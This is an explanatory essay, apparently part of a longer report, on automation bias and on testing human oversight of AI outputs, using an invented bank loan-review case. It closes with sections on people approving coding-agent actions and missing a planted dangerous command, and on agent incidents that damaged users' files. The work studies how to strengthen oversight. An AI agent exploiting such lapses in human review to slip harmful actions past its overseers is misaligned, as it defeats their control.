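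*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes the usual definition of automation bias, by Mosier and colleagues. They define it as using automated cues instead of looking for information and thinking it through. This bias leads people to follow wrong recommendations (commission errors) and to miss problems because the system didn't flag them (omission errors). The definition doesn't cover a reviewer who notices a mistake but says nothing, or one who had no time to look.

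The table lists seven reasons for approving a wrong output and what the bank would observe if each were at work.

| Reason | What the bank would observe |
|---|---|
| Following a wrong recommendation | The officer decides a file correctly without the score and wrongly with it |
| Missing what the system didn't flag | Missed errors cluster in files without a warning, though the officer finds such errors when no file carries warnings |
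| Attention that falls as reliability rises | After a long run of good decisions, the officer spends less time per file and catches a smaller share of errors, even on quiet days |
| Accepting advice that fits a stereotype | The officer accepts a refusal more readily for one group when the files are otherwise identical |
| Lack of time | The same officer catches more errors with three minutes per file |
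| Fear of overriding | The officer calls a decision wrong in an anonymous exercise but confirms it under their own name |
| Loss of skill | The officer's unaided decisions get worse over months of using the system |

Nearly all of these observations are comparisons, so the bank can't make them from its ordinary approval log. Several reasons can also apply at once, since an officer who is short of time has more cause to rely on the score.

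### Following a wrong recommendation

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

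The gap between 80% and 20% probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help that radiologists got from correct ones. The harm should be measured against how they would have rated the same mammograms with no suggestion. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. If the AI tends to fail on the children who are hardest to diagnose, clinicians would do worse on those children even without it.

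*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, avoids this problem by comparing each person's answers before and after they see the AI's output. The AI's feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong (9.6 points among students). These drops are much smaller than the mammogram gap, but the tasks differ, and people who have already committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it.

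In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to check scans of 200 knees for a torn cruciate ligament, with and without AI. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. However, 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with AI were associated with automation bias, which affected clinicians at all levels of expertise.

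The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes made with AI, not of all readings. If every clinician read all 200 knees in each round, there were 8,000 readings per round, of which about 1,024 were wrong without AI and 288 with it. Automation bias then accounts for about 131 readings, or 1.6% of the total. If the AI had prevented fewer of the other mistakes, leaving 600 in total, the same 131 would have been 22% of them. A better AI can therefore make automation bias look worse by leaving fewer other mistakes.

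The numerator is the number of readings in which the AI misled the clinician. A crossover design, in which the same people work both with and without the AI, suits this count. The natural rule is to count a knee that the clinician diagnosed correctly alone and wrongly after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. Requiring the AI's diagnosis to be wrong matters because people sometimes change their answer on a second reading for no particular reason. The remaining 54.5% would include scans that the clinician got wrong both times and scans on which the clinician rejected correct advice.

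### Missing what the system doesn't flag

Suppose the bank's system adds a warning when an applicant's stated income doesn't match their bank statements. After a few months, the officer may check income only when the warning appears. If the system misreads a statement and gives no warning, the officer won't look for a mismatch that would have taken seconds to find. An investigator who searched the log for bad advice that the officer followed wouldn't find any, because the error was a missing warning.

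In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran two experiments comparing false positives with false negatives and found no significant difference in how readily people followed the AI. These experiments don't test this problem, because the AI made a suggestion in both cases. People can follow a suggestion that nothing is wrong, whereas a missing warning like the bank's gives them no advice to follow.

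AI tools for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, draw a box around a suspected polyp and leave the rest of the picture unmarked. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they used such a tool. The doctors may have been waiting for the box instead of searching, or they may have been searching more efficiently. To tell which, one would have to count the polyps they missed outside the boxes.

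### Whether people notice that a system is getting worse

In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and takes away the practice they need to step in. Monitoring is especially demanding when a system has worked flawlessly so far, a point for which Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency and bias is a standard source. If the bank's system got only 0.1% of its decisions wrong, the officer would meet one wrong decision every two days, after about a thousand correct ones.

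Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when a system that began well starts to fail. Their 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In those last ten cases, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue to the malfunction.

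Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported the decline in reliability.

There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so the 58% is also the share of wrong recommendations that participants rejected. They accepted the other 42%. The same participants made the opposite mistake in the first block, where the AI was right 90% of the time. They were less accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected some correct advice. Depending on how many of the AI's errors they caught, they overrode between about 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations.

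Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. This did not help, though the researchers had expected it to because participants would have their own view to compare with the AI's. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who judged first were also no more likely to notice the decline. A rough calculation from the reported spread of scores puts the 13-point gap at about 1.7 standard errors, which is too weak to conclude that judging first does harm, but the study gives good reason to doubt that it is a reliable safeguard.

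The accuracy of participants' unaided first answers stayed about the same across the four blocks. From the second block onwards, these answers were more accurate than the ones participants gave with the AI's help, which means that participants were changing right answers to wrong ones.

One possible reason is that the AI's wrong answers made physicians doubt themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell as the AI got worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgment instead of the system's, but they describe this as exploratory.

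Deferring was reasonable at the start. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time, the AI really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is right about 86% of the time, so changing one's answer is usually sensible. But by the same figures, they should disagree in only about two cases out of ten, and in the last block this physician would have disagreed in about eight. The mistake was to treat each disagreement separately without asking why there were suddenly so many.

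In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave used the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The term fits an officer who reads the score and clicks better than it fits the physicians who listened to a recording, gave their own answer and then dropped it, because the physicians had first done their own thinking.

The order did matter in another study, described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics. Both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. That AI was a language model that explained its answers, whereas the heart-sound AI only labelled a recording "normal" or "abnormal". A persuasive explanation may do more than a label to keep people from forming their own view.

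The heart-sound study is small and artificial in some ways. Of the 48 participants described as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience didn't affect the results. Everyone got the blocks in the same order, so tiredness might have contributed to the decline. The last block combined two faults, so their effects can't be separated. The study also doesn't really test whether attention falls after long success, because participants saw only ten cases before the system got worse. A doctor who has used a good system for two years might be slower to notice that it had got worse.

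### Advice that fits what the reviewer already believes

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) use the term selective adherence for people following algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype they hold. Suppose the bank's system refuses two applicants with identical finances, one of whom belongs to a group the officer considers unreliable. If the officer confirms that applicant's refusal but questions the other's, a general tendency to trust the system can't explain the difference.

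*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, then trained AI models to predict the results. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if their choice performed well.

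Some professionals decided alone. Others had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

People followed the two AIs equally often, despite the warning. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, people discriminated against women and Italians, so human oversight didn't filter out that AI's preference for men. Still, people often ignored the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

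The research centre's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which is part of the centre, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that overseers were as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one, and that oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both summaries are accurate. Advice that people mostly ignore can still change the overall result if it pushes every close decision in the same direction.

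Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, and not automation bias. They also report that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. People's own preferences could explain this without selective adherence, since they influenced choices to the same extent with a fair AI, a generic AI and no AI. Someone who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that prefers men, even if the AI has no special effect on them. Showing selective adherence would require evidence that the same advice influences people more when it fits their stereotype.

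It is also debatable whether the people who followed the generic AI made a mistake. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI completely than they did by making their own choices, and the generic AI predicted performance slightly better than the fair one. Following the generic AI was wrong by the standard of equal treatment, but participants' pay depended only on performance, as a bank employee's bonus might.

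### Too little time and reasons not to object

An officer with 57.6 seconds per file may approve wrong decisions without any bias. A sensible officer might carefully read the 160 files that fit into a day and confirm the other 340 unread. The log would then contain two distinct groups of files, with nearly all the corrections in the group that was read. An officer who spends about a minute on every file and trusts the score too much would produce a more even pattern.

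*Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output influenced the quality of their decisions. Checking is therefore worth recording, but the finding doesn't explain why people check too little. A reviewer may skip the file because they trust the score, or because they have 340 more to get through.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Explaining the predictions raised it to 63.9%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors argued that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably make such errors worse. That is a reasonable prediction, but the experiment didn't test it.

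Reviewers may also see an error and decide that objecting isn't worth it. Gaudeul and colleagues spoke with 13 of their participants in interviews or workshops. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and didn't express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

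This is evidence of loyalty and uncertainty more than of fear, and 13 volunteers can't show how common either is. At the bank, an officer who is afraid of blame should override approvals much more readily than refusals, even when the system makes both kinds of mistake equally often. If the officer overrides a refusal and the applicant defaults, the bank can trace the loss to the officer, but if the officer overrides an approval, the bank will probably never find out whether the applicant would have paid. A bank that loses more from bad loans than from turning away good applicants would see some of the same pattern, so it would have to allow for that before blaming fear.

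### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a system for long enough may become worse at the task the system does. They would then no longer recognise a wrong answer, even if they were attentive and had plenty of time.

The best-known evidence comes from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, that share fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall.

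A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

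AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found no lasting improvement or loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

The two studies measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations but not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If they are right, a hospital should worry most about the day its system fails and doctors who are used to the AI suddenly have to work without it.

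The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors would allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors who were still learning may have improved enough to hide a loss. The two studies also used different measures of detection.

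Neither study shows that people who lose skill approve more wrong outputs, because both tested how well doctors find polyps without help. Testing the link at the bank would require measuring how well officers judge applications unaided over time, then checking whether those whose judgment worsened most also missed the most system errors.

### How far the experiments apply to real work

Experiments on automation bias usually contain far more AI errors than a hospital or bank would tolerate. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, and the AI made at least one false finding on half of them. Researchers use high error rates because lower ones require more cases. At an error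 rate of 5%, they would need 240 mammograms instead of 40 to show each radiologist 12 wrong suggestions.

People who see many obvious errors in an experiment may become suspicious and catch more than they would at work, so the experiments may understate the problem. But the experiments could also overstate it, because participants know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong and often have less information than usual. The physicians who judged heart sounds couldn't examine the patient or look at other test results, which might have helped them reject more of the AI's errors.

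Some evidence from actual care suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. They presumably rejected the rest, doing considerably better than the radiologists did with wrong suggestions about mammograms.

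Studies that find too little reliance are also a serious objection to treating automation bias as the normal human response to AI. The hiring and banking professionals ignored advice that would have earned them money. In Berger and colleagues' data, when correct AI advice contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted it only about a third of the time. The heart-sound study found both too much and too little reliance within one session. People seem to have trouble telling when to trust AI, rather than a fixed level of trust that is too high, so they rely too much on poor systems and too little on good ones.

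Asking reviewers afterwards how much the AI influenced them reveals little about whether it helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their answers, but apparently not whether it had improved them.

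### How to read an approval rate

A reviewer of a good system should seldom disagree with it. Rare disagreement is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, though people often cite it as evidence. At the invented bank, where 95% of the system's decisions are correct, a perfect officer would approve 95% of them. If the system's error rate were 1%, a perfect officer would approve 99%.

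The approval rate combines two quite different numbers, the share of correct decisions that the officer approves and the share of wrong ones:

approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − w) + e(1 − d)

As before, e is the system's error rate, d the detection rate and w the false override rate. The table compares four officers at the bank.

| Officer | Approves correct decisions | Approves wrong decisions | Overall approval rate | Chance that an approved decision is wrong |
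|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Detects 30% of errors, spoils 2% of correct decisions | 98% | 70% | 96.6% | 3.6% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Overrides 5% of files at random | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The last two officers have the same approval rate, but one corrects every error and the other catches errors no better than someone who hasn't read the files. An officer is a rubber stamp if they approve wrong decisions as readily as correct ones. The bank can detect this only if it knows which decisions were wrong.

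The approval rate also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Among the 2,000 applications closest to the threshold, where the invented system is wrong 15% of the time, a perfect officer would approve only 85% of its outputs. An officer who switched from reviewing all files to reviewing only these would seem much stricter, even if their judgment had not changed.

It is more informative to compare the approval rate with how often the officer would agree with the system without seeing its score. Suppose the officer judges 80% of applications correctly alone, and makes mistakes independently of the system. The officer would then agree with the system 77% of the time. If the same officer approves 97% of decisions when the score is visible, the score must be changing about a fifth of their answers. This proves that the score strongly influences the officer, but not that the officer is using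 bad judgment, since the system is right more often than the officer and most of those changes are improvements. However, the bank can't describe the 97% as agreement between two independent opinions.

Changes in the number of overrides over time can help too. If a software update doubled the system's error rate to 10%, the officer who catches 30% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct decisions should override about 480 decisions a month instead of 340. If the number stayed at 340, the officer would be catching a smaller share of errors or wrongly overriding a smaller share of correct decisions, and the bank would have good reason to check which.

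A low approval rate can be just as misleading. In the last block of the heart-sound study, the physicians approved the AI's output in only 42% of cases, but every one of those approvals was a mistake. A hospital that saw only the approval rate might think its staff were being properly strict.

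## Designing the review and testing whether it works

Once the bank knows why its officer approves wrong decisions, it has to decide what to change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce risks reliably. The paper derives them from law, philosophy and psychology and doesn't test them experimentally, but a bank can turn each one into a check.

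| Condition | What it requires | How the bank could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The reviewer's action can really change the outcome | Have the officer reverse ten test refusals, then see what letters the system would send |
| Understanding | The reviewer knows enough about the case and the system to see what is wrong and what to do | Ask the officer to find the error in a file and name the right correction, with no time limit |
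| Self-control | The reviewer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Compare the errors caught in the first and last hours of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to reduce the risk, and no other interest outweighs this | Compare decisions made anonymously with decisions made under the officer's name |

A reviewer's interventions must be able to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or interventions that the workplace ignores.

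The bank needs all four checks because a missed error doesn't show which condition failed. For example, an officer who misses an error at four in the afternoon but finds it when given unlimited time already knows enough about credit risk to catch it, so more training in that subject won't fix the problem. Sterz and colleagues treat each condition as a matter of degree but don't specify how much is enough, so the bank has to set its own standard.

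### What the reviewer sees, and when

People who see a system's answer before forming their own tend to anchor on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants were no more accurate with the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

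To reduce this anchoring, reviewers could judge each case before seeing the AI's output. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case first partly countered the anchoring, although people liked the system less. But judging first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound study, who had to settle any disagreement with the AI by themselves. It may work better if disagreements go to a colleague instead.

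Recording the first answer is useful even if it doesn't improve decisions, because it lets the bank measure how the score changes them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the standard procedure for this, in which people make an initial judgment, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Suppose the officer does this for 200 files with known answers. If the officer corrects 14 wrong answers after seeing the score and changes 6 right answers to wrong ones, the score helps overall, but the bank can also study the 6 files where it did harm.

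The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that questioning an AI in conversation can help people rely on it more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but can also lead them to rely on it when it is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

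These results are compatible if explanations help mainly when they give people something to check. "Monthly income of 1,400 euros, from the March statement" lets the bank's officer open the statement and find that the system misread it. The officer can't check "Unfavourable income profile", although it sounds like a reason. An organisation shouldn't judge an explanation by how confident reviewers feel, since they can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

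Showing people the system's uncertainty has also produced mixed results. *First Impressions* cites a study of house-price estimates in which a confidence score helped people match their trust to the system's reliability, but Sterz and colleagues note that the benefits seem inconsistent across studies.

They also describe a stricter method called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, that answer takes effect, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from the set.

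The bank would have to choose the probability carefully. Its system is right 95% of the time, so it could meet a 95% guarantee by always proposing one answer and never asking the officer. With a 99% guarantee, at most about 100 of the month's 10,000 sets would leave out the correct answer, and the officer would see the other 400 or so errors. How many correct decisions the officer would also have to review would depend on how well the system can tell its doubtful cases from its safe ones. The guarantee also assumes that new applicants resemble the past ones the bank used to set it, which may not hold in a recession.

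### How many cases, and how many reviewers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops collected opinions and didn't measure which approach caught the most errors.

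The bank's arithmetic supports reviewing fewer cases, because errors cluster near the approval threshold. But if the system selects the cases, no person sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining cases would let the bank estimate how many errors it is missing, but wouldn't catch most of them.

A second reviewer helps most when they judge the file independently. In Berger and colleagues' calculations, people who hadn't seen the AI's answer broke ties well enough to beat ordinary AI advice overall. This is in some tension with Banks (2026), who argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals build the expertise they need for oversight by talking to each other. Banks worries that AI systems' apparent certainty discourages people from asking colleagues. Reviewers can address both concerns by recording their answers separately and then discussing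 the case.

### Protecting people who override the system

Many organisations require reviewers to give a written reason when they depart from the system's output. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who expect to have trouble justifying an override may confirm an output they doubt, but that feeling accountable could also make people more attentive. The bank could reduce some of the pressure to confirm, and keep some of the added attention, by asking for reasons in a random tenth of all decisions, whether the officer confirmed or changed the output.

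Pay and duties also affect how people review. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason not to open a difficult one. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to prevent unfair hiring decisions but also invite only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict if fairness means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. Rewarding overrides wouldn't solve the problem, because people may change correct outputs just to feel needed.

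The case for these protections rests mostly on argument. The bank could test them by changing the reporting rule for one group of officers and comparing their detection and false override rates with those of another group.

### Testing with planted errors

An organisation rarely knows which of its ordinary decisions were wrong. To test a reviewer, it can plant cases with known mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches.

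Suppose the bank plants 50 errors and the officer catches 40. The measured detection rate is 80%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 67% to 89%. If the officer catches 32 out of 50, or 64%, with another screen design, the bank can't be confident that the second design is worse. If the true rates were 64% and 80%, the bank would need roughly 120 planted errors for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

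The bank also needs the false override rate, which takes many more files to measure. If the officer wrongly changes 4 of 200 correct decisions, the rate is 2%, with an interval of about 0.8% to 5%. At a detection rate of 80%, the ratio of detections to false overrides, measured as rates, could be anywhere from 16 to 100. The bank needs a ratio above 19, so this test can't show whether the review helps. With 20 wrong changes in 1,000 correct files, the interval narrows to about 1.3% to 3.1%. The ratio is then about 22 even at the low end of the detection interval and the high end of the false override interval.

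Using 1,000 correct files and 50 wrong ones also keeps the error rate close to the usual 5%, so the test files give the officer no more reason than usual to be suspicious.

The choice of planted errors can also distort the result. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The results don't measure how people perform, but a test of human reviewers could easily have the same gap. If the bank only plants wrong incomes and never removes a second payslip, it won't learn whether its officer notices missing documents. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

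### Whether planted errors are fair and realistic

A planted refusal must never reach a real applicant. The bank could alter anonymised copies of old files and have the system intercept them before it sends any letters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a test of how people approve the actions of a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands. The test made one permission request show a clearly dangerous command but changed only the text on the screen, so approving it did no damage.

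The test also deceives the reviewer. Anthropic's testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. A bank could tell its staff that test files exist without saying when they will appear. Mitchell and colleagues support planted errors but warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. The bank could reduce this risk by reporting results for the whole team and agreeing in advance not to use them for dismissals, although that is harder in a team of one or two.

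Reviewers who know about the tests may try harder, which would make the measured detection rate too high. They may also learn to recognise the planted files, or override anything slightly unusual to avoid missing one. The last reaction would raise the rate of false overrides, which is another reason to measure both rates. To check for the other two reactions, the bank could have a colleague reread some ordinary files without seeing the original decision. If an officer catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of those the colleague finds, the officer is probably recognising the tests, or the bank is planting errors that are too easy.

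### Checking a list or measuring performance

Regulators face the same choice on a larger scale. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* by Langer, Lazar and Baum compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or the auditor can have reviewers oversee the system for a while and measure whether they notice and correct its errors.

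With a checklist, an auditor can quickly and easily discover that a reviewer has no way to override the system. But a reviewer can satisfy every item and still miss most errors. The list could also grow without end, since an auditor might add maximum shift length, on-screen text size and many other items. Punzi and colleagues intend their checklist for recruitment systems only to help providers collect evidence and consider whether their design is adequate.

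Performance tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need time, money and people who know how to run experiments. The results may not hold in another office, or after a software update or a change of staff. Fairness tests still depend on which standard the auditor chooses.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for example by running a performance test when the list gives an unclear result. Testing only in those cases would miss an office that has perfect paperwork but is poor at detecting errors. It would be safer to use the list to find obvious failures and then test a sample of the offices that pass. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates, reasons and review times, but adds that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily show good oversight, so auditors should also read individual cases.

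### Redesigning Setup B

The bank can now apply these measures to Setup B. All the figures are invented, including a monthly cost of 6,000 euros per officer. The baseline is the officer who detects 30% of errors and turns 2% of correct decisions into errors.

1. The bank lets the officer reverse any decision without a manager's signature, and puts the applicant's file and the main factors beside the score.
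2. It sends the officer only the 3,000 refusals and the 1,000 approvals closest to the threshold. The 6,000 clear approvals go out automatically.
3. It hires a second officer and allows three minutes per file. The screen hides the score until the officer has recorded a decision.
4. If that decision differs from the system's, the other officer reads the file without seeing either answer. The bank changes the system's decision only if both officers disagree with it. It mixes in some files where the first officer agreed, so that receiving a file isn't a hint.
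5. It stops using the number of files closed in performance reviews.
6. Each month it plants 50 errors and rereads a random 300 of the clear approvals.

If the bank reviews every refusal, a person considers each refused applicant's case before the decision takes effect, which matters for Article 22. The bank may still need an exception for the automatic approvals, since a loan contract has legal effects too.

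Suppose the 4,000 selected files contain 350 of the month's 500 errors. At the old rates, one officer would correct 105 of those errors and wrongly overturn 73 correct decisions, leaving 318 wrong decisions in the selected files. The clear approvals would contain the other 150 errors, so the bank would end up with 468 wrong decisions at no extra staff cost.

Suppose the first officer, with three minutes per file and no score to rely on, disagrees with 60% of the system's errors but also with 8% of its correct decisions. If the bank acted on all these disagreements, it would have 582 wrong decisions, more than with no officer. Now suppose the second officer supports 80% of the justified changes and 20% of the mistaken ones. The bank then corrects 168 errors and creates 58, leaving 390 wrong decisions.

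| Version | Files for first reading | Time per file | Monthly staff cost | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup B today | 10,000 | 57.6 seconds | €6,000 | 540 |
| Selected files, one officer | 4,000 | 144 seconds | €6,000 | 468 |
| Selected files, two officers | 4,000 | 180 seconds | €12,000 | 390 |

Selecting the files removes 72 errors at no extra cost. Hiring the second officer removes another 78 for 6,000 euros, or about 77 euros per error, which is cheap if a wrong decision costs the bank or the applicant hundreds of euros. The first and second readings, the planted files and the audit take about 243 of the two officers' 320 monthly hours. The remaining 77 hours can cover breaks, holidays and appeals.

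The result depends heavily on the second officer. If that officer supported half of the mistaken changes instead of a fifth, the bank would have about 478 wrong decisions, more than with one officer reading the same files. The bank should therefore try the new process on part of its caseload and measure these rates before hiring anyone permanently.

### When an AI agent asks for approval

The bank's officer makes one decision per applicant, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to approve dozens of actions in a single task. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A high approval rate doesn't prove by itself that people approve without reading, and they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

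The planted command is better evidence. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed, so adding a human to the classifier would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

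Anthropic was testing its own product, and in August 2026 it used the results to justify making the classifier the default for many users. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests, which could explain part of the decline. But even if people were three times as careful at work, they would still miss more than half of such commands. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

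Review fails partly because of the approval requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't show what would happen to their files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

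People who check an agent's output carefully may not check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action such as reading a password file can do harm without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices were more likely to approve actions without a close look, so warnings alone may not help much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may reflect fatigue or deadlines. It suggests that approval requests should show whether the user can undo the action.

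In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues collected proposals for helping people oversee agents. They group them into six kinds.

| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Users record their own view first, choose when to see the AI's, or say what evidence would change their mind; the agent waits for explicit verification before a consequential step |
| Choosing what needs a decision | Set limits on what the agent may do alone, group related changes into one review, and let software check what doesn't need judgment |
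| Monitoring the oversight | Plant errors, watch for falling review times, and compare the agent's summaries with its raw logs |
| Training | Practise the task without AI, and learn to notice one's own lapses of attention |
| Workload | Enforce breaks, rotate tasks and share long jobs between shifts |
| Roles | Choose people with the right expertise, who don't benefit from approving, and remove volume targets |

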